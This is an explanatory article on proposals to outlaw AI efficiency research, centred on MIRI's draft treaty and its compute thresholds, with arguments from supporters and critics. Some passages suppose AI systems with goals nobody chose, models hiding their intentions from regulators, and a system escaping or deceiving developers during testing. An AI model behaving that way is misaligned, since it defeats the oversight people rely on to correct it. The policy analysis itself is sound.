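# Unintended effects of restricting AI efficiency research

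## What would be restricted, and why efficiency matters

AI efficiency research is work on algorithms, training methods or data that lets a developer reach a given AI capability with less computation. Some proposals to halt advanced AI would restrict this research by law. They aim to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, mainly by limiting the size of the training runs that produce AI models. They would also restrict research because a size limit alone weakens over time as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips.

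*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap training runs, track AI chips and restrict certain research. No such restriction on research is in force, but the draft is useful to debate because it specifies what would be forbidden.

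### Compute, algorithms and data

To train a model, a developer runs examples through a large network of adjustable numbers, measures the error in the output, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce it. The developer repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total is the model's training compute.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithmic advances and data as the three inputs to progress at the frontier, the highest level of general-purpose capability at a given time. More compute allows developers to train larger models on more data. Algorithms determine how much capability each operation yields, and they sometimes enable abilities that no model had before. Both the quality and the quantity of data matter.

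A gain in one input to AI development can substitute for a gain in another. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI gives two examples of easy gains that the field has already used up (Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Without needing more chips, developers removed duplicated text from training data scraped off the web and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data for a given compute budget.

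Capability depends roughly on physical compute multiplied by an efficiency factor. In recent years, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. MIRI's draft puts the yearly gain from algorithms at threefold, which makes the combined growth fifteenfold. A perfect freeze on compute would stop the fivefold growth but not the threefold growth, which is about two-fifths of the total on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli uses a similar share, attributing 46% of the growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete to algorithms and the rest to compute.

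### What happens to a fixed cap

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, and efficiency improves threefold a year. After *t* years, the same capability takes 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP, which is 3.3 × 10²³ after one year, 1.1 × 10²³ after two and 3.7 × 10²² after three. Shortly after the fourth year, it falls below 10²² FLOP, the threshold below which anyone could train without permission under the MIRI draft.

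Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations and 7.3 days to perform 10²². A set of sixteen cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. At the three-year mark, a project that originally required 10²⁴ operations would need 3.7 × 10²², which the same chips could perform in 27 days.

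By the same calculation, a developer who stays exactly at the cap of 10²⁴ would after three years get results that require 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10²⁵, and about 30 had done so as of 2025, by MIRI's count. To keep a cap effective, a government therefore has to either lower it every year and look for ever smaller clusters of chips, or slow efficiency gains. The MIRI draft allows for lowering the cap and also includes measures to slow those gains.

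### How fast efficiency improves

These calculations depend on the threefold annual rate, which is uncertain. Scher and colleagues take it from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In Tadepalli's account, the study estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in pretraining (the first and usually largest phase of training) halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, so rounding up to three makes little difference. The 95% confidence interval matters more, because it runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If the compute needed halves every 4.5 months, a capability that first took 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 3.9 × 10²¹ after three years, well under MIRI's monitoring threshold. If it halves every 14.3 months, the same capability would still take 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and inspectors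 would be monitoring the run.

Efficiency also sometimes improves in jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues credited the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in compute on its own, which Scher and colleagues equate to around two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who lowered the cap on a steady schedule would have had no warning of the jump.

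Later work has revised the estimate both up and down. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests there may be no single rate of progress. In experiments that retrained older network designs with and without individual innovations, the compute savings depended heavily on the size of the run. For runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of algorithmic progress might amount to only a factor of 20, compared with the 22,000 implied by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' trend and the 32 that Moore's law gives for hardware. The switch to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, made up 72% of the gains (in logarithms) at 2023 levels of compute, and most of the remainder came from rebalancing model size against data. Tadepalli, working from the same experiments, estimates that the part of the gain that does not depend on scale was 2.6-fold over 2012–2023, or about 9% a year.

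If that is right, part of what looked like algorithmic progress came from growing compute, because the transformer's advantage widened as runs got bigger. That part would stop if compute were frozen, so a cap would work better than the threefold rate suggests. However, the small runs in those experiments used about a hundred million times less compute than MIRI's upper limit. They are weak evidence of how fast efficiency would improve at 10²⁴, where the transformer already has most of its advantage.

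The highest estimate comes from MIRI, whose Technical Governance Team published "Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year" on the *MIRI TGT Blog* in December 2025. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model has reached. At 60× per year, the 10²⁴ capability would need 1.7 × 10²² after one year. The title is tentative, and one blog post by advocates of restriction is weak evidence for so large a number. Some prices have also fallen very fast, though. Tadepalli cites declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year in the price of a fixed level of capability, but warns that these also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large one's output. After he removes the effect of hardware and looks only at models with published weights, the price of a fixed score on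 a test of graduate-level science questions falls about 3.2-fold a year. That figure is for running models, whereas the compute estimates are for training them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures efficiency improvement more directly, by looking for later models that match an earlier one with less compute. It had too few starting models, over too narrow a range of compute, to test whether the rate of improvement depends on scale, so that dispute remains unresolved.

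The table applies the training-side estimates to the same starting point. The image-recognition row uses a nine-month halving time, as Tadepalli does.

| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | FLOP needed after three years, from 10²⁴ today |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-independent gains in language models (Tadepalli) | 1.09× | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| Image recognition (Tadepalli) | 2.5× | 6.3 × 10²² |
| Pretraining of language models (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 2.7× | 5.1 × 10²² |
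| Rounded figure in the MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | 3× | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Catch-up progress (MIRI Technical Governance Team) | 60× | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Tadepalli pools four of the published estimates, including the one based on prices, into a central rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. He notes that the sources differ by an order of magnitude. The middle of the table is a reasonable working assumption. If the top row is correct, a ban on efficiency research would be nearly pointless for a decade, whereas a compute cap would be nearly useless without such a ban if the bottom row is correct.

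The rate of efficiency progress also matters because AI systems now do some AI research themselves, and greater efficiency lets the same chips run more of them. Tadepalli modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating without new chips or staff, and it did in 49% of his simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. He warns against reading 49% as a probability. His model also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of training compute, which a cap is meant to create, would hold progress back.

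### The text of Article VIII

The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold. For runs between 10²² FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10²⁴, the developer must report the run in advance, hand over code, give supervised access to data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would prohibit a run of that size.

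Article VIII then turns to research. Its umbrella term is Restricted Research, and in the November 2025 report it has four categories:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems"
- methods for distributed or decentralised training that would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, and training methods built to evade the thresholds
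- advances in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or their components
- designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips.

The first category is where efficiency research falls, though the second catches some of it too.

A Research Controls division would sort all Restricted Research into two classes, Controlled and Banned. Controlled Research could continue, but the state where it takes place would have to monitor it and open it to the division for review. The draft forbids both Banned Research and assistance with it, such as funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, so a lecturer who explained a Banned technique to a seminar would be in breach along with the laboratory that invented it.

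Article VIII lets the division decide which research goes into which class and redraw the line "in response to changing conditions", subject to a veto by the United States or China. If a delay would pose a security risk, the head of the coalition's technical body can act alone to move the boundaries of Restricted Research for thirty days. A researcher with an idea for cheaper training could therefore read the article and still not know whether pursuing the idea would lead to a review or a penalty.

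The draft also limits training runs above 10²² to techniques on an approved list. A new method that nobody has banned therefore can't be used in any medium-sized run until the technical body adds it to the list.

### Two versions of the same article

A second, considerably broader published text appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting ASI. Its *Article VIII* defines Restricted Research to include any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that would improve capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". It doesn't use the qualifiers "dramatically" or "significantly". Because it includes deployment and use, it covers the cost of running a finished model as well as the cost of training it. The text also restricts training methods optimised for consumer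 hardware, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

The November 2025 report narrows most of this. It restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. It also adds a paragraph that permits and encourages work on specific applications, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The website's Article VIII has no such paragraph.

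However, the report's notes to the article describe something closer to the broad version. Scher and colleagues write there that the ban would have to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train", and they include algorithms for inference, the running of a trained model. Elsewhere in the report they hope for a restriction that is "relatively narrow" and does little damage outside AI, but concede that it may have to be somewhat broad within AI. The notes are not treaty text, but an official who has to decide what "dramatically" means would probably start with them.

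Whether a research result is restricted can depend on which wording applies. Suppose a doctoral student finds a faster method for attention, the step in which a transformer compares each piece of a text with every other piece. Standard attention needs compute that grows with the square of the text's length, and the new method cuts the total compute for training a language model by 20%. Under the website text, this is Restricted Research because it improves the efficiency of development. Under the report's article it probably is not, because a 20% saving is hardly dramatic, but under the report's notes it is. The narrow reading also has a flaw. Five successive savings of 20% would cut the compute requirement to about a third, which is a year of progress at MIRI's rate, yet a test that looks at each paper separately could pass all five.

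Suppose a hospital team uses a tenth of the usual compute to train a system that reads chest X-rays. If the saving comes from better labelling of X-rays, the report's exemption for applications clearly covers it. If it comes from a new optimiser, the procedure that decides how to adjust the network's numbers, the exemption is less clear. It then depends on whether the optimiser would work as well on a general-purpose model, which the team may not know. Under the website's wording, the medical purpose would not exempt the work. And if the team designed its method to train on an ordinary hospital workstation, the clause on consumer hardware applies whatever the source of the saving.

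### Official proposals and predicted side effects

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) kept that admission in the abstract when they republished the proposal under the same title in conference proceedings that July.

In the United States, the closest official proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on September 23, 2026 and Representative Greg Casar brought to the House a day later. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new federal department had staff and safety rules, and that both bills went to committee. Sanders and Casar's one-page outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists a ban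 on superintelligence, a pause, a new agency and prison terms of up to 20 years, but does not mention research on algorithms or efficiency. To account for improving algorithms, the bill would have the head of the department adjust the threshold every year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that official would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to 3.7 × 10²³ operations within three years to keep it at the same capability level. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress convenes in January.

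Critics of extending such bans to efficiency research predict four side effects. Governments would run or sponsor the forbidden research in classified programs, whose results, and sometimes existence, are secret by law. Tacit knowledge, the know-how that papers do not fully record, would collect in the few established developers licensed to do the restricted work. Safety research, including interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings), would suffer because it relies on many of the methods a ban would cover. Independent people who are free to publish would be less able to check developers' methods, claims and conduct, and dangerous developments would be more likely to escape notice.

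## The case for restricting research despite the costs

Supporters of research restrictions mostly accept that the restrictions would have side effects. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited to propose it. Their claim, which they present as mainly descriptive, is that a government that wants to prevent ASI has to stop the research leading to it, because a halt that covers only chips would eventually fail.

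### Three risks in continued research

The most predictable risk to compute limits is steady progress in efficiency. The MIRI draft allows no more than sixteen H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If efficiency improves threefold a year, inspectors have to cut that limit to a third each year to keep the same assurance about unmonitored chips. The limit falls to about five chips after one year, two after two years, and 0.6 after three, when it begins to cover powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and they think it would be wrong to try. In *The Closing Window* (2026), also from MIRI, Peter Barnett puts the end point at a single consumer graphics chip that can train a catastrophically dangerous model, by which time limits on compute would be close to useless.

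How soon that happens depends on the rate of progress, which is disputed. Tadepalli estimates that gains that don't depend on scale are 9% a year. At that rate, the limit would still be about twelve chips after three years. At MIRI's highest estimate, 60-fold a year, it would be a quarter of a chip after one year.

Steady progress gives a regulator warning, but a sudden jump may not. Scher and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which reduced the training compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If a method that good appeared under the draft's cap, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that previously took 7.2 × 10²⁴, more than twice the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. They worry in particular about better ways to use inference or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), which could improve existing models without a large training run for inspectors to notice.

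The transformer is also an imperfect example. In the retraining experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, its advantage grew with the size of the training run, so a group with a small hidden cluster might gain little from a similar discovery, or fail to recognise it.

Scher and colleagues also fear approaches to AI other than deep learning, the training of many-layered networks that all current frontier models use. They expect these alternatives to need far less compute, but cite no source for that. Their best argument is that people learn from much less data than AI models do, so much more efficient learning must be possible. This shows that such methods can exist, but it doesn't show that anyone is close to finding one, and Barnett calls the possibility speculative. If someone did find one, a cap measured in FLOP would offer almost no protection.

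Barnett argues for acting early because all three risks would be hard to reverse. He rates lost control over chips as difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress and new paradigms as almost impossible. Although a government can search for chips it should not have let a company sell, it can't withdraw an algorithm that thousands of people have read.

### The premises and their critics

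The case for restriction rests on four premises:

1. ASI built soon would probably be catastrophic.
2. A cap on compute will fail to prevent it if algorithms keep improving.
3. A legal restriction would slow work on algorithms enough to keep the cap effective.
4. The restriction's side effects would do less harm than it avoids.

If all four hold, governments should restrict the research as well as the compute.

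Yudkowsky and Soares hold the strongest form of the premise about catastrophe, expecting training to produce systems with goals nobody chose. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, they compare this to evolution, which favours organisms that survive and reproduce yet produced humans who crave ice cream and Doritos. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify restrictions. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, given AI that outperforms humans at every task. They also cite Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. These estimates are opinions, and there are no past superintelligences to check them against. But with about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance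 of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, so supporters can concede that restrictions have many side effects and still think them worthwhile.

Some critics reject the case at this point. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an article in Persuasion, replies to Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a worldwide prohibition. The article supports regulating AI but treats the takeover scenario as a science-fiction trope. It argues that advanced AI is more likely to protect humanity than destroy it, for example by designing vaccines against engineered viruses. If that is right, the later premises hardly matter. The vaccine example is a weaker objection to the MIRI draft than to a general halt, because the draft permits work on drug discovery and the continued use of existing models.

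Someone can accept the danger without supporting a research ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti describes a draft bill that would prohibit superintelligent AI but let other AI development for defence and competitiveness continue. That leaves open whether the bill would prohibit efficiency research.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, takes the danger seriously. Still, in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he guesses that a large coalition could rely on compute limits for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, if it tightened them as algorithms improved. He uses an estimate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would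 catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, because the research needs compute for experiments.

Barnett gives a much shorter time than Carlsmith. He thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. The two claims are compatible because Carlsmith is estimating when someone could build and deploy a world-ending system, not when progress would resume. If efficiency triples each year, models trained at the cap would be noticeably better within months but might still be far from ASI. Nobody knows how far, and that uncertainty is the best reason supporters of research restrictions have for not relying on the cap alone.

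A cap also wouldn't limit the compute available for algorithm research as much as Carlsmith hopes. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an earlier study by Barnett of the innovations used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced around half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, and eight is half the number the draft lets anyone own without monitoring. A cap would still hold back ideas whose value only shows in large experiments.

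### Whether illegality would deter researchers

In *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ban would greatly slow research on AI algorithms, even though no law can stop people from thinking about them and some researchers might share results through an underground network. Today the work is legal, companies put billions of dollars into AI, and universities fund research on it. Few people will continue if doing so brings the police and intelligence agencies to their door. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations. The authorities would pursue the rest as they would someone enriching uranium in a garage.

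Scher is less optimistic and informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to about 1–10% of its level before the agreement, because researchers would face possible prison sentences and social stigma and investors would withdraw. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

Nobody has measured either figure. Scher cites research on why people obey laws in general, but has no data on what AI researchers would do. The two guesses are also about different things, one about people and the other about effort. A state laboratory with a few hundred staff would be a tiny share of the people but could account for most of the remaining effort.

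If progress were proportional to effort, even the upper end of Scher's range would make a large difference. With a tenth of today's effort, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 12%, and the compute needed for a given capability would take ten years to fall to a third. This assumption probably overstates the ban's effect, because researchers now duplicate much of each other's work, and the few who carried on could concentrate on the most promising ideas. If progress instead followed the square root of effort, efficiency would still improve by about 41% a year, and the compute needed would fall to a third in a little over three years.

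The record of past controls is mixed. Carlsmith notes that governments already outlaw some research on chemical and biological weapons, and he thinks a serious domestic ban generally deters people, although the incentives to break one would be stronger for AI. Cryptography is a less encouraging precedent for supporters of restrictions. *Restricting dangerous research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how American rules in the early 1990s forced companies to export software with weaker encryption. Opponents known as cypherpunks printed encryption algorithms in books and on T-shirts, and one of them, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program on the Internet.

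The cypherpunks thought the rules were unreasonable, and online commerce needed the encryption they restricted. Yudkowsky and Soares are counting instead on people widely understanding that the research could kill everyone. How well restrictions deter researchers therefore depends partly on whether they believe this. Those who think the danger is a fantasy would have much the same reasons to defy the restrictions as the cypherpunks had.

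Both estimates also concern human researchers. Barnett warns that restrictions aimed at people would be far less effective once AI systems can automate AI research, and Scher thinks AI might be doing a substantial share of that research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. The threat of prison does not deter a model, and someone with unmonitored chips could run many copies. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that progress by Anthropic's models on clearly defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed since the period from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Supporters of restrictions see this trend as a reason to act sooner. It also means that estimates of deterrence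 based on human researchers may be out of date before any treaty is ready.

### What supporters concede, and their reply on state power

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and the United States' technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. They also concede that a government could abuse centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends. In a later paper, Scher writes that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use verification methods for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. He adds that well-meaning officials could apply the restrictions badly and damage research that the agreement permits.

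Scher and colleagues reply that power would become more concentrated without a halt. If a private company builds an ASI that it can control, they expect "perhaps 1-10 individuals" to control it. Those people could have unrivalled economic and military power and little public oversight. A halt would leave time to build institutions first. They think multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency could reduce the risk of abuse in the meantime.

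The figure of one to ten people is a guess, but it is plausible for a company with a few dominant executives. The reply supports halting ASI more strongly than it supports restricting research, because a compute cap without research controls would also prevent that concentration for as long as the cap held. The promise of narrow powers is also hard to reconcile with Article VIII, which lets officials redraw the boundaries of Restricted Research as conditions change.

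Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection differently in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* (If Anyone Builds It). They argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would add little to state power, particularly since the treaty would forbid governments to build ASI too. They also argue that acting soon would require less surveillance. Cutting-edge AI now needs huge numbers of specialised chips, so enforcement need not intrude on ordinary life any more than nuclear controls do. If research continues, a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years, and enforcement would then have to reach into homes.

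Carlsmith agrees that controls on compute could be tolerable, but he thinks the surveillance needed for high confidence that nobody is doing illicit algorithm research would be "extremely scary", much more so than monitoring chips. His main worry about international restraint in general is concentration of power. Critics like him can accept that ASI is dangerous and that better algorithms erode a compute cap, and still reject the premise that the side effects of restricting research are the smaller harm.

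Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, also objects to the consequences of restriction, in his case those of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Its sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen argues that, by their own description, the bill would criminalise systems now in use, and its penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The provision he criticises applies to AI systems, not papers or lectures, but officials would face a similar problem with efficiency research if they had to judge each method by what it might lead to.

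Delay also does harm. Carlsmith discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that people alive today would gain from a pause of at most a few years, because some of them die each year while they wait for the medical benefits of safe ASI. On this view, the value of a pause depends on how fast the risk falls during it, however high the risk is at the start. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and calculates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from ASI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects the first years of a pause to meet that standard easily, but is less sure about decades. If he is also right that a compute cap could hold for the first few years by itself, a research ban would mainly extend the pause into later years, when each year of delay probably reduces the risk less.

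## The case that restrictions would do more harm than good

Critics of restriction often argue both that it would fail, because the research would continue elsewhere, and that it would do harm even if it succeeded, for example because enforcing it would require a police state. Answering one objection can strengthen the other, since stricter enforcement makes a restriction less likely to fail but more dangerous if it works.

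Most of these critics write about a pause on advanced AI in general. Few discuss efficiency research separately, and some of their arguments support restricting it if there is a pause.

### The pause that governments would enact

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against an AI pause. She accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe, but thinks almost all of the danger from AI with the wrong goals comes from a fast takeoff, in which one or a few systems suddenly become far more capable than the rest. If progress is gradual, developers can use well-tested models to help check slightly stronger ones. She is fairly optimistic about alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend, because researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. However, the numbers are easier to read than to understand, which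 is why interpretability research exists.

Belrose argues that people should judge a pause by the version governments would actually enact. She expects that version to leave out important countries, because each would gain money and military power by refusing to join, or by joining and cheating. She doesn't think the chemical weapons ban is an encouraging precedent, since those weapons are far less useful than AI that could do most human work.

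Belrose expects illegal laboratories in the pausing countries to use chips abroad over the Internet and to care less about safety than legal ones. The least cautious researchers would join laboratories in other countries, perhaps remotely, and governments there would invest more to get ahead. Safety researchers who stayed within the law would need official approval for work that might also improve capabilities. She compares this to the US Food and Drug Administration slowing medical research. She does not estimate how many researchers would leave or how long approvals would take, and she expects some of her predictions to be wrong.

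If the law defined a frontier model by its size, Belrose expects developers to keep their models below the legal limit on parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and use them more efficiently. A pause based on model size would therefore reward efficiency research. Belrose thinks this would distort the field, but Scher and colleagues could cite the same prediction as a reason to restrict efficiency research too.

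Belrose also fears that hardware would keep improving during a pause, so that capabilities would jump when it ended, causing a fast takeoff. Better algorithms would add to the jump. If efficiency research stayed legal under a five-year compute cap and efficiency tripled each year, each operation would accomplish 243 times as much by the time the cap ended. If a ban slowed the gain to 41% a year, as it might if a tenth of today's research effort continued, the factor would be about 5.6. This fear, too, is therefore a reason to restrict algorithms along with compute, except for those who, like Belrose, would prefer no pause at all.

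Belrose later clarified that she makes both of the critics' claims. She thinks a global pause that achieved its supporters' aims is unlikely and would still do more harm than good, because the institutions enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. For the second argument, she refers readers to Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett of MIRI).

### Pauses that become permanent

Matthew Barnett is undecided about a brief pause, but he opposes one with no end date. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that have no fixed expiry and delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

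A government could pass such a ban deliberately, but Matthew Barnett also describes how one could arise by accident. Germany declared a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. Building a nuclear plant is still legal in the United States, but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators kept adding requirements. Some moratoriums do end quickly, such as the one scientists adopted in 1974 on recombinant DNA, the splicing together of genetic material from different organisms. A few selected cases can't show how often pauses become permanent, but Barnett gives a reason to expect it with AI. Many people mainly fear that a model will hide its intentions even under close examination, and if regulators demand proof that it isn't doing so, developers may be unable to provide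 it for decades. Officials would also grow more reluctant to end the pause as the jump in capabilities they expected to follow became larger.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. He opposes "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI" because he thinks it is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He prefers a rule that lets developers build more powerful systems once they have shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they can control them. That rule gives companies a standard to aim for, but nobody yet knows how to provide the assurance, so Matthew Barnett's objection applies to it too.

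Matthew Barnett makes these critics' most direct argument against restricting efficiency research. He starts from an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs and reasons that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which he priced at roughly $1 million in 2023. The MIRI draft would allow training runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP. If he is right, a cap at that level can't prevent human-level AI forever, and a government that wanted a lasting pause would have to stop algorithms from improving.

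Much of the improvement in AI efficiency comes from small experiments and published ideas. Matthew Barnett thinks that to halt it, states would need an unprecedented global monitoring system and police who suppressed "what is ordinarily considered free speech". He compares the problem to tax havens, which survive because each one profits, even though governments share an interest in ending them. He expects the profits from AI to be much larger. He concludes, with some uncertainty, that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state. He would prefer a police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he doesn't think the arguments for catastrophe are strong enough to justify one.

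His estimate from the brain supports the claim that this will happen eventually, but it doesn't indicate when. It also doesn't follow that governments would build the police state. They might find the surveillance intolerable and abandon the pause, in which case the restriction would fail without leading to tyranny.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how long people alive today should want to wait for ASI. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and a successful ASI would raise that to 1,400 by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then increases life expectancy if the chance of extinction is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives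 an expected 42 years.

He then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe from launching now, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), and *m*₁ is the rate after success (1/1,400). Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year, so that *r* is about 0.105. An initial risk of 50% then justifies a wait of about nine years and four months, and an initial risk of 20% a wait of about eight months. Below roughly 19%, the formula favours launching immediately.

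In a later version of the model, the rate of safety progress varies. Until a sufficiently advanced system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for around a year, followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

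A restriction on efficiency research would do nearly the opposite, because it would delay the system that researchers would learn most from. In some of the scenarios, it would even be better to speed up the earlier stage. The model is therefore a stronger argument against Article VIII than against a halt just before deployment.

The result depends on two assumptions that supporters of restriction would reject. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations also count. He also assumes that developers can safely study a system that capable before they release it. If such a system could escape or deceive them during testing, a late pause would begin after the danger had started.

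Bostrom doesn't treat his model as a policy recommendation, partly because a badly made pause could backfire. He lists fourteen ways this might happen. Five fall under the first of the critics' two claims, and another five fall under the second.

Five of the arguments describe a pause that is evaded or achieves nothing. Regulation might add paperwork without reducing the real risks, or the work might move underground or to less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could push it into the military, and parties to an international agreement could cheat. Hardware and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ended. In an extreme case, dangerous models would run on consumer hardware and nobody could govern them, which is the outcome Peter Barnett wants research restrictions to prevent.

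Five other harms could occur even if everyone complied. A premature pause could make people less willing to accept a later, more useful one. A pause could also cause a recession and make countries more hostile to each other, or prolong exposure to dangers that better AI would have reduced. The system of control could push society toward totalitarianism, and the pause could become a permanent ban.

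The remaining four are effects of campaigning for a pause. If governments ignore a warning and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave it lose credibility. A campaign could intensify international competition by advertising how much the technology matters, or drive some activists to violence. It could also lead AI companies to unite defensively and marginalise safety researchers. Bostrom finds these possibilities plausible but gives no probabilities, and he says a failed campaign might still bring more money to safety work.

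### Critics who doubt the danger

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, disputes the premise that ASI would probably be catastrophic. In December 2025 he argued in The Dispatch that calls to ban superintelligence rest on speculation. According to ITIF's summary, he thinks a ban would halt scientific progress, weaken the economy and national security, and break with an American tradition of free inquiry. He wants the government to monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems instead.

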